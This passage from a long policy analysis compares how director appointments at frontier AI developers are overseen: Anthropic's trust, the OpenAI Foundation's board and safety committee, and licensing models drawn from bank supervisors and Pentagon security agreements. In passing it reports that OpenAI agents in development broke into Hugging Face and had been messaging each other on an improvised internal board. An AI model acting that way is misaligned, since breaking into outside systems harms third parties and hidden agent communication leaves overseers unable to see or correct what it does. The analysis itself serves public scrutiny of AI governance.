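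The trust's four appointments suggest a preference for people who have run large organizations or held senior government posts. That would fit the trust's limited role, since a director at Anthropic needs to question powerful executives and understand how a big institution can fail. But four appointments are too few to show that the trust has a policy, and it could have arrived at the same list by asking well-connected people for names of people they know.

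These directors' roles on the board show where the trustees' judgment has had the most effect. In late October, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the safety and risk committee, and Hastings was lead independent director. If the trust chose Liddell, it had chosen both members of the committee most directly concerned with dangerous models. Neither member came from AI research, so the trustees' own expertise matters more.

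### Whether trustees need to understand AI

In 2023, Anthropic said that it had looked for trustees with thoughtfulness, strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and effects. The first five were:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organization RAND;
- Kanika Bahl, who led the development charity Evidence Action;
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
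- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend;
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US.

By late October 2026, Shah was the only one of the first trustees still serving, as chair. The other members were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The fifth seat was empty. Christiano, the AI alignment specialist among the first trustees, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

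The reasons given for recent appointments reflect the change. When Cuéllar joined, Shah told Anthropic that the trust needed leaders who understood AI's part in geopolitical competition, and praised Cuéllar's background in law, governance and international affairs. Shah cited Stubbs's experience leading large scientific collaborations, and Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs's record of following evidence against the prevailing view. These are sensible reasons to choose a trustee, but none of them concerns the ability to judge whether an AI system is safe.

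Kingston argues that the trustees are now strong on foreign policy and economic disruption but weaker on alignment and the risk of losing control of AI systems. Kingston quotes Stein-Perlman, who called it potentially "quite concerning" if the trust had lost its AI safety experts and was also appointing people from other fields to the board. Mowshowitz similarly describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

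One worry is that trustees who can't assess a technical safety argument may choose directors for their seniority and reputation. If those directors can't assess such an argument either, they will rely on the executives to explain it. The company's managers would then be judging the safety of their own work, even if every director were honest and free of financial ties.

The strongest reply is that trustees judge people rather than models, and must find out whether a candidate has conflicts of interest, has enough time, and will stand up to a popular chief executive. A former central banker who has dealt with a financial crisis may be better at this than a brilliant researcher who has never managed anyone. The directors can hire specialists, and Narasimhan's experience of drug approvals may be more useful for weighing evidence of danger than knowing how to train a language model. If Kevin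 Frazier is right to describe the trust as a gamble on its members' character, technical credentials probably would not solve its main problem.

The current trustees also have some familiarity with AI. Stubbs uses AI tools in research every day and has written about the difficulty of reproducing results when models give different answers to the same question. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. This background makes the trustees less likely to dismiss AI's dangers without considering them, though it is not the same as being able to examine a developer's safety claims.

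The reply works well for three of the four parts of fitness (integrity, independence and available time) but less well for competence, because recognizing expertise in a field usually takes some knowledge of it. A trustee from outside AI can check that a candidate has published respected research or led a safety team, but may struggle to tell a rigorous expert from a merely confident one. The trustees can ask Anthropic to pay for advice, but they would then depend on the company they are meant to check, which can refuse requests it considers clearly unreasonable.

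Expertise also matters after the trustees appoint a director. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and must decide whether the directors they chose are performing well enough to stay. A trustee notified that the company plans to transfer a highly capable model needs some idea of what that model could do.

The trust can combine judgment with technical knowledge because it acts as a group. One experienced alignment researcher among five trustees could question candidates about safety while the others assessed their character and independence. The registration statement still lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, and the trust had an empty seat that such a researcher could have filled.

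## OpenAI's nonprofit parent as the gatekeeper

OpenAI's gatekeeper is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which fills every seat on the company's board. This gives it wider power over appointments than Anthropic's trust has. State attorneys general can take a charity's directors to court. Anthropic's trustees must pursue their trust's purpose, but no public official appears to have the power to make them.

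### The case for a charity

A charity's directors may not run it for private profit. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General confirms that the Foundation's directors have duties to its mission and to the public. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A Foundation director who backed a reckless candidate for the company's board to please investors would breach those duties.

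The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are "all of humanity", according to the state of Delaware's announcement in Delaware News. Humanity can't sue, but Delaware law lets the state's Attorney General act for a charity's beneficiaries. California's Attorney General supervises charities that hold assets in California. Both attorneys general are elected politicians.

The two states also secured a stricter rule for safety and security. On those matters, the company's own directors must consider only the mission, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC balance it against stockholders' financial interests. In the example of the $1 trillion developer, the directors would have to ignore the shareholders' expected gain of $39.5 billion.

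Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, sees the Foundation's shares in the company as a further strength. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), he argued that the better the company does, the more those shares are worth and the more the Foundation can spend on charity. The Foundation held about 26% of the company at the restructuring. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the holding was worth about $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025, plus $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

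But this stake also gives the Foundation a motive that Anthropic's trust lacks. A 26% owner of the hypothetical developer would expect to gain about $10.3 billion from the dangerous release. No director would personally receive that money, but a director could sincerely believe that another $10 billion for curing diseases would serve humanity. The mission-only rule seems to forbid this reasoning in safety decisions, since the Foundation is a stockholder. Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the Foundation's right to extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which could bias it towards speed.

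A duty to a mission also depends on the mission's wording. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. The memorandum limits further changes by tying the company to the Foundation's mission and requiring the Foundation to notify California before consenting to a new mission for the company.

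### What the California memorandum requires

Several of the memorandum's clauses bear directly on who sits on the two boards and how outsiders can judge them.

| Clause | Requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Only the Foundation's board appoints company directors; it can also remove them | In force |
| 10 | The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's | Met by Zico Kolter |
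| 14 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Met by Paul Christiano, on the usual reading |
| 15 | A majority of the company's directors are independent | Disputed |
| 16 | Only independent directors sit on the company's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations | No public confirmation as of September |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report known |
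| 21 | Directors on both boards take yearly training on their duties to each | No public confirmation as of September |

The Foundation has the sole power to appoint directors under clause 2 only while it holds Class N shares, a special class that its board may give up. The board would probably have to notify the Attorney General first, because it must give notice before consenting to a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't separately list surrendering the shares as something that requires notice.

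Under Clause 10, the chair who leads safety oversight owes no duty to the company's stockholders. To stay informed, the chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive any safety information the company's directors receive.

The training under clause 21 is a weaker protection. The company's chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach directors how to oversee the company. Good training could help an honest director notice when the two roles conflict, but the director would still have both roles.

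#### Who decides that a director is independent

Under clause 15, an independent director can't be an employee or manager, which is easy to check. The company's board has to decide whether any other tie compromises a director's independence, so directors judge their own colleagues.

The result depends heavily on how strict they are. Not For Private Gain lists six of the company's nine directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

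- Sam Altman, the chief executive, has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince run Nubank and BNY, both business customers.

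If only Altman's job counted against independence, eight of the nine directors would be independent. If every tie counted, only three would be, and OpenAI would breach the agreement. The board needs to accept only two of the five outside directors with ties as independent to reach a majority of five. *Our structure*, OpenAI's account of its governance, already described Taylor, D'Angelo and Ogunlesi as independent members of the Foundation's board before Vélez and Vince joined.

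Critics have also pointed to directors' personal investments. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment written for the agreement's first anniversary, cites trial documents on a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo held shares. Owning shares doesn't prove that either of them influenced the contract, but someone outside the board should probably assess such interests.

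#### What the Attorney General can do about a director

The Attorney General's rights concern the rules for choosing directors much more than the choices themselves. The Foundation must notify the Attorney General before it uses a charter amendment to give up its sole right to appoint the company's directors, but it can appoint or remove any individual director without notice. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. Officials could object to a director at one of these meetings, but the Foundation would not have to act.

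California could also sue, and disputes under the memorandum would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. A lawsuit would be simplest over numerical requirements, such as how many directors sit only on the Foundation's board. It would be much harder to prove that a bank's chief executive lacked independence, or that appointing one breached a duty to humanity, because courts usually defer to directors on questions of judgment.

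### The appointments of 2026

On July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince had joined both boards. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers. Vince runs BNY, a large financial services company, and was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. The Foundation cited their experience leading global institutions through technological change, their disciplined governance and their commitment to philanthropy. Taylor added that their experience would help as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

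Experience managing risk at a large bank is relevant to overseeing a frontier developer. But the Foundation gave no reason specific to AI safety, and it didn't mention that both men's companies were OpenAI customers.

Those ties may be less serious than they first appear. Hock Tan's company received money from Meta, whereas Nubank and BNY pay OpenAI, so they don't depend on it for revenue in the same way. But a customer may still want favorable terms or early access to new models, and its chief executive may be reluctant to delay a product the customer is waiting for. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters without knowing the size and terms of the contracts.

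The next appointee, Paul Christiano, joined the Foundation's board and its SSC on September 9. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior and results they can verify.

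Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the Foundation can pick directors for their willingness to challenge the company, because a board that wanted only agreeable colleagues would probably not have chosen someone who had made that statement. But Christiano attends the company's board only as an observer, without a vote, as does Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The two directors best known for research on AI safety are therefore the two who can't vote on the company's decisions. Clauses 10 and 14 keep some overseers separate from the company, but the Foundation has applied them in a way that also keeps this expertise off its board.

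Christiano is keeping his government post at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation announced his recusal from the center's evaluations of all developers' models, which protects OpenAI's competitors from an evaluator who sits on a rival's board. The announcement didn't mention a matching recusal at the Foundation, where he might have to consider government findings about an OpenAI model.

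Christiano's government role may have become more sensitive since then. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center, apparently the same one under a new name, were reporting informally to a White House office. If Christiano still advises the center, a member of OpenAI's main safety committee works for an agency with closer ties to the White House than it had when the Foundation appointed him.

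### The one-year deadline and the mission report

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, so Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. The appointment met Delaware's terms.

California's wording leaves a little more room for argument. Clause 14 refers to "at least one current NFP director", where NFP means the nonprofit. This could mean someone who was already on the board when the parties signed, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI instead recruited a newcomer, and no existing director gave up a seat at the company. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that Christiano's appointment satisfied the requirement, though it calls it the bare minimum.

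Not For Private Gain found no first mission report in early September 2026, and none is known to have appeared by early December. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date. If the year began when the restructuring closed, the report was more than a month late by then. OpenAI could reply that it needs time after the year ends to write a report covering the full year.

The delay makes it harder to judge the Foundation's choices. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to identify which directors it considers independent, explain the standard it applies and describe how directors handle their duties to two boards.

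### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them make up the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned. These reasons have some merit. Directors who sit on the company's board know far more about its executives than an outside body would, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to request information. Two separate boards might also spend months disagreeing while the company waited for a decision.

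This arrangement is a problem when the Foundation needs to judge the company's directors. Suppose Kolter and Christiano ask the Foundation to remove the directors who approved a release that the two consider a betrayal of the mission. The other nine people voting would all be directors of the company. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to join them.

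The balance has changed little since the restructuring:

| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep the two roles apart, and that if they put the company first, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless". This is persuasive because the problem can arise without bad faith. A person who has spent months helping to plan a product will find it hard to step back and judge, on behalf of a charity, whether the plan was reckless. The directors would still have their legal duty, but those who breached it may also be the people best placed to notice the breach.

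Most of this difficulty would go away if a majority of the Foundation's directors served only on its board. The Foundation has eleven directors, so that means six, and four of the nine who now sit on both boards would have to leave the company's. They could still attend its meetings as observers, as Kolter and Christiano do, which would address much of OpenAI's concern about fragmented governance.

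Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a news account of the 2025 deal, said the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". The work of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is the best public evidence against that claim.

### Has the safety committee used its power?

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations. According to OpenAI (2024), Taylor chaired it and Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he helped review his own company's safety decisions. Altman left the committee that September, and Kolter became chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. The restructuring agreements kept the committee at the Foundation and confirmed that it can halt a release even when the release falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

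Besides choosing directors, the Foundation can stop a dangerous release through its Safety and Security Committee, without changing anyone on the company's board. Anthropic's trust doesn't have this second safeguard. If it chooses poor directors, its trustees can only advise or replace them.

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. He said that on many other occasions, its requests for information or data before a final review had also delayed a model.

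Kolter's testimony is significant evidence because he gave it in court, about specific events that others at OpenAI would have known of. It shows that the committee does more than approve whatever executives propose, and that its awkward questions can slow a release even without a formal order.

It is harder to tell from the testimony whether the committee is independent. The company may have accepted the delays because it respected the committee, or because they were short and did little harm to its business. The public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee could delay launches from 2024, so the requests might even predate the restructuring. The real test would be a long delay to a major product while a competitor was gaining ground, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever asked for one.

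Kolter was also describing decisions about releases, while the Hugging Face break-in began with models still in development. OpenAI researchers later said that the company's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised internal board since May 12, the date of the trial transcript containing Kolter's testimony. The committee's authority extends to development, but it can only act on problems it knows about. After the break-in, OpenAI had the committee oversee the investigation but did not disclose whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Sizov (2026), reporting on Christiano's appointment for a Ukrainian news site, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

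Finding such problems early takes staff as well as authority. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any Foundation employee was assigned to oversee the company, although the company must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. In June it was still looking for an executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization".

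The same shortage affects vetting. Vetting a prospective director seriously means examining their investments, business contracts and past conduct, and repeating the work as those change. The memorandum puts the nominating committee at the company, and the Foundation has no known comparable team. The Foundation's directors may do this work themselves or hire outside help, but most of them would then be investigating people about to join them on the company's board.

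### What a share offering could change

In June 2026, OpenAI took a first formal step towards selling shares to the public, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A public offering would not automatically end the Foundation's power to appoint directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most new kinds of stock that can vote in director elections, or to change its charter in ways that single out and harm the Class N shares. California would also get 21 days' notice of any amendment that materially reduced Class N rights, and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review it. But nine of the eleven people deciding for the Foundation would also be directors of the company.

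The attorneys general might have more influence at that point than at any time since 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta credited "extensive negotiations" for the concessions California secured when OpenAI needed the state not to object. A company about to sell shares would again have a strong reason to avoid a lawsuit. However, if the offering did not change the Class N rights, the states might have no formal occasion to reopen the terms.

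The Foundation's protection against other shareholders would probably weaken. They already have a vote on removing directors, which needs a two-thirds majority. If every share carries one vote on removal and the Foundation owns a fraction *f* of the shares, the others can remove a director against its wishes only if this proportion of their own votes supports it:

(2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*)

With the Foundation holding 26%, investors would need about 90% of the other shareholders' votes to remove a director. Not For Private Gain estimates that a fundraising round in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3%, which would lower the requirement to 86%. If later share sales reduced the stake to 15%, investors would need 78%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but directors would know that investors could more easily remove them for putting safety first.

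In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) expects financial pressure to prevail under any of these structures, because AI developers need so much capital that they end up resolving conflicts in favor of financial interests. The delays Kolter described are a counterexample, though they may have cost OpenAI little money. After an offering, the share price would reflect each delay within hours, and the SSC would have to stand by its decisions while shareholders, including many employees, lost money.

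Going public would also help vetting in some ways. OpenAI would have to disclose significant dealings with its directors' companies, as Meta does, so outsiders might learn how much money passes between OpenAI and Sierra, Nubank or BNY. The Foundation's control would probably let OpenAI claim Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies, but the memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors and an independent nominating committee.

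## A licensing regulator as the gatekeeper

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation have power over directors because those two companies gave it to them. Meta and SpaceX made no such arrangement. A legislature could cover all four by creating a regulator that had to approve each new director of a frontier developer before the person joined the board. Shareholders, trustees or a foundation would still choose the director, and the regulator could only approve or refuse. The AI statutes now in force don't appear to require this, but European banks and some American defense contractors work under such a rule.

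### The case for the state

Most of the people a frontier model could hurt own no shares in the company that built it, and governments have the job of protecting them. Like Anthropic's trustees, a regulator's staff would gain nothing from a reckless release. But the trustees answer mainly to one another, while a regulator answers to politicians whom voters can replace. An American agency would still answer only to Americans, even though an accident could hurt people anywhere.

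A licensing regulator could refuse a nominee just because there was too little evidence of fitness, whereas California's Attorney General has to prove a breach of duty in court.

The regulator could also obtain that evidence. A law could let officials demand details of contracts, shareholdings and the reasons a nominee left earlier jobs, and make it an offense to lie to them. Companies would probably share much in confidence that they would never publish.

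A licensing regulator could cover the whole industry, which no trust or foundation can do. Its refusal would stop even Zuckerberg or Musk from seating an unfit director. Under a common rule, a company with demanding directors would also no longer compete against rivals free to choose compliant ones. Representative Greg Casar, who is sponsoring a bill to restrict advanced AI, made a related point about safety commitments in general in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He said that leaving companies to set them by their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

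But a veto would not stop Musk from proposing one loyal friend after another. The law would also have to settle whether it applied to people already on boards. If it exempted them, Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman would never be vetted. Including them would let an official remove a founder from the board, which would give politicians a strong reason to pressure that official.

### How bank supervisors approve a director

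Bank supervisors have the most developed procedure for vetting directors. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises 112 large banks and banking groups. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, shares the work with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Since 2016 both British regulators have applied a regime for "senior managers", who include board chairs, chief executives and some executives below the board.

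The steps are much the same in both places:

1. The bank picks a candidate and notifies the supervisor. British banks must do this before the appointment, after making their own assessment of the person.
2. The candidate answers a questionnaire about career, finances, other posts and possible conflicts of interest. The supervisor checks the answers against its own records, and British firms also collect references from previous employers.
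3. The supervisor interviews some candidates, mostly for top jobs. Carrier Management (2015) reported that the PRA could ask senior industry figures, nicknamed "grey panthers", to sit in, along with specialists in subjects such as technology or financial crime.
4. The supervisor decides by a deadline. European guidelines allow four months. British law allows three, and the government wants to cut that to two.
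5. The supervisor can approve the candidate with strings attached. The ECB may set a condition, which the bank has to meet for the person to count as fit, or an obligation, which the bank must carry out but which doesn't decide the outcome. It can also make a recommendation.
6. If the supervisor intends to refuse, it tells the bank first. The bank then usually withdraws the application.
7. Anyone who does receive a refusal can challenge it. British cases go to a specialist tribunal. A bank can ask the ECB's internal review board to look at a decision again, or go to the EU's courts.
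8. The supervisor can reopen the question later if new facts emerge, and can remove a director who is no longer fit.

The bank keeps the power to nominate and elect directors. Officials never have to find a good director, so their job is easier than that of Anthropic's trustees, but they also can't improve a weak list of candidates.

### How many nominees fail

Formal refusals are very rare. The Bank of England (2021) disclosed that the PRA had received 6,323 senior-manager applications in the five years from March 2016 and had refused none, explaining that it had never needed to.

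Withdrawals are a better guide to how supervisors use their power. Baker (2009), in *FSA vetting leads 10% of applicants for top bank jobs to drop out*, reported many withdrawals soon after the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's regulator, began vetting senior staff. Carrier Management gave figures for the candidates whom the FSA's successor, the PRA, had interviewed. ECB Banking Supervision counts only withdrawals that followed a warning of a likely refusal.

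| Supervisor and period | Cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial Services Authority, to September 2009 | Applications for senior jobs | Almost 10% withdrawn |
| PRA, nine months of 2013 | 45 people interviewed | 2 withdrawals (4.4%) |
| PRA, 2014 | 60 people interviewed | 4 withdrawals (6.7%) |
| PRA, March 2016 to March 2021 | 6,323 applications | No refusals |
| ECB, 2025 | 1,672 notifications | 30 withdrawals (1.8%) |

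These rates aren't directly comparable. The PRA's interviewees were a selected group, and some of the British candidates may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to the vetting. The figures also can't include people whom a bank never proposed because it expected trouble. That effect could be large or close to zero.

According to the ECB's report, its supervisors had concerns about at least one criterion in 40.85% of assessments, most often about time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. They attached conditions or other provisions to 9.15% of decisions, for a total of 27 conditions, 122 obligations and four recommendations. So the approval process seems to change the terms on which people serve more often than it keeps them off a board. At OpenAI, a supervisor of this kind might have approved David Vélez on condition that he took no part in decisions affecting Nubank.

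A year earlier, the ECB had attached provisions, including 55 conditions, to 14.5% of decisions. Banks may have proposed better people in 2025, or the ECB may have become more lenient while trying to speed up its procedures, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

The evidence that approval produces better boards is weak. The PRA evaluated its own regime and found that 95% of the firms it surveyed saw a positive effect on individual behavior, according to Financial Institutions News. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and the question was about behavior, not the quality of boards. The regime also makes named managers personally accountable for parts of the business, which could by itself explain the whole effect. A convincing study would compare similar banks with and without approval, which is difficult when the rule covers every bank.

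### The Pentagon's outside directors

Government approval of directors is not foreign to the United States. A company with a foreign owner that wants classified US contracts has to keep its owner away from the secrets. One common way is a special security agreement. ISI Defense's *What Every FSO and Executive Needs to Know About FOCI Compliance*, a guide for contractors, explains that under such an agreement, outside directors approved by the government must outnumber those representing the foreign shareholder. (FOCI stands for foreign ownership, control or influence.)

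The foreign owner nominates the outside directors. The Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, called the Defense Security Service until 2019, then decides whether to approve them. It collects a questionnaire from each nominee and another from the official who put the name forward, and describes these forms as essential to its oversight of the companies.

The operation is small. The agency expects 256 people a year to spend 45 minutes each on the forms, according to PolicyRisk's *DoD Asks for Feedback on Director Security Check Form* (2025). Its estimate in the Federal Register (2022) was 250. These totals count both nominees and the officials who nominate them. If each nominee has one nominating official, the agency vets about 130 people a year.

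The Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) set out how the agency planned to vet nominees for outside director and proxy holder. Nominees had to be US citizens and would normally have no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or its owner, though the agency could make exceptions in writing. The agency expected to reject anyone already on more than three other boards, unless there was good cause. It also wanted to be told about any new role that would take an approved director more than 250 hours a year.

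Under these rules, OpenAI directors Vélez and Robin Vince would each probably need a written exception because they run companies that buy from OpenAI. At Anthropic, Vas Narasimhan would have to explain how running Novartis left him enough time for the board.

The agency also planned to consider each nominee alongside the rest of the board, though it had no say over the other directors. It reasoned that a board of only security experts might ruin the business, while a board of only executives might be careless with secrets. An AI regulator could likewise accept a banker on a board that already had two alignment researchers but question the same banker's appointment to a board that had none.

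Approved directors must serve on the company's Government Security Committee. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* requires them to make sure the agency is told of any known attempt to violate the security agreement. If a director fails to meet their duties, the agency can withdraw its approval after giving notice and a chance to respond.

Brower and Capito, two lawyers writing for companies, warn in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (2025) that it can be hard to remove a problematic outside director, who may complain to the government about improper control. A director at SpaceX who wanted to question Musk might see the same arrangement as useful protection. A regulator that approved directors would achieve very little if a founder could dismiss them the next day.

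The precedent has limits. Contractors accept these terms as a condition of classified work and could give up the contracts instead, whereas a developer could avoid the terms of an AI license only by ceasing to train frontier models. Defense officials also have a detailed manual for measuring a director's performance. Nobody has written an equivalent for overseeing a company that builds systems its own researchers don't fully understand.

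### What the AI bills would license

Licensing proposals for AI have circulated in the Senate since 2023. That year, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to register with an independent oversight agency, according to The Verge Today's *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*. Their 2025 bill focused on models rather than companies. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

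Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the most detailed proposal in July 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent organizations to check developers, but would not license the developers themselves. A developer would have to hire one of these verifiers once it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The verifier would report at least every six months on the company's safety framework and its "governance policies and practices".

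That last phrase may be the closest any of the bills comes to covering directors. A verifier could perhaps report that nobody on a board's safety committee understood AI, and recommend a remedy. But it would be commenting on a board already in place, and would have no vote on who joined it.

The bill would also make large developers register and disclose who owns them. A private company would have to name anyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a listed company would have to name only those with 50% or more. If the 50% threshold refers to shares rather than votes, Meta would not have to name Zuckerberg, who owns 13.5% of the shares. Developers would not have to name their directors in the registration.

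*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as mainly a way to make developers' conduct visible, with an emergency authority added. Anthropic later circulated its own draft, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls a variation on the Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's version would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

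Two further efforts surfaced in September. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) described talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a duty to design against catastrophic risks. The government could block the most advanced models if it judged them unsafe, and companies could challenge it in federal court. The senators had not published a text.

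The other effort was Casar's bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call reported that companies would then submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before its public release. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who evade the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It doesn't mention vetting directors.

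The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's "voluntary" framework for frontier models already requires permission in practice. That framework, too, concerns models rather than directors.

Lawmakers have understandably started with models, because officials can test them and prevent harm directly by blocking dangerous ones. A government that could do this reliably might have little need to vet directors. But tests before release come too late to prevent accidents during development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill both try to cover that earlier stage. Even under those bills, officials would see a company's work only at intervals, while its directors can question the executives all year.

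### Finding people who can judge

A regulator would need staff who could tell whether a nominee understood AI, and the developers it supervised would want to hire those same people. Paul Christiano's ties to OpenAI, Anthropic's trust and the government's AI center show how few such people there are. An agency that wanted someone with his experience to interview OpenAI's next director would find few candidates without ties to a developer.

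Most vetting doesn't require that kind of expertise. Checking two of the ECB's three most common concerns, time commitment and conflicts of interest, takes diligence and access to documents more than technical knowledge. A competent investigator could count a nominee's other jobs or read a contract between OpenAI and BNY. Judging the third, experience, takes some knowledge of the field, but a regulator could bring in a specialist for that part of the interview.

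The PRA takes advice on candidates from industry veterans, known as grey panthers, who know which questions expose a weak candidate. These advisers may also have worked with the candidate, share the industry's assumptions or hope for another job in it. The PRA limits this risk by making the decision itself. An AI regulator would face a further problem. A banker who retired five years ago still knows a great deal about banking, but someone who left AI research five years ago has missed most of what matters. The regulator would therefore have to choose between independent advisers and up-to-date ones.

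The FRONTIER Act contains partial answers. It would require verifiers to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. It would also provide for expert panels to advise officials on granting and revoking verifiers' licenses, and charge developers for the cost of registration. A regulator of directors could use all three devices. Fees matter because an agency that can't come close to matching developers' pay will end up relying on free advice from the industry.

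### Waiting for an answer

The ECB's approvals took an average of 113 days in 2025. British firms have complained for years about how long approval takes. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) acknowledged that backlogs had caused firms significant problems, but reported that the regulators had since cleared them. The FCA's median time for senior-manager applications fell to 38 days between April and June 2025, according to Financial Institutions News (2025).

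An AI regulator would have far fewer cases than the PRA, which made 1,130 approvals in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the UK government. Anthropic, OpenAI's company and Meta have 28 board seats between them, and most don't change hands in a given year. A small office could deal with each nominee in a few weeks if its staff understood the industry.

Companies can also leave board seats empty when no regulator has to approve directors. Jay Kreps's seat on Anthropic's board was still vacant after 138 days. That is longer than the ECB's average approval time, but an approval process would have added to the time spent searching. A law could limit the harm from delays by setting a short deadline for approval and letting nominees attend meetings without a vote while they wait.

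The UK government has concluded that some senior managers don't need advance approval. Under its plan in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), regulators could let firms assess candidates for certain roles themselves and simply notify the regulator. Supporters expected faster hiring and more regulatory attention to the most important jobs. A minority of respondents feared that standards would vary between firms, and that a group's headquarters could push through unsuitable people without an outsider's approval.

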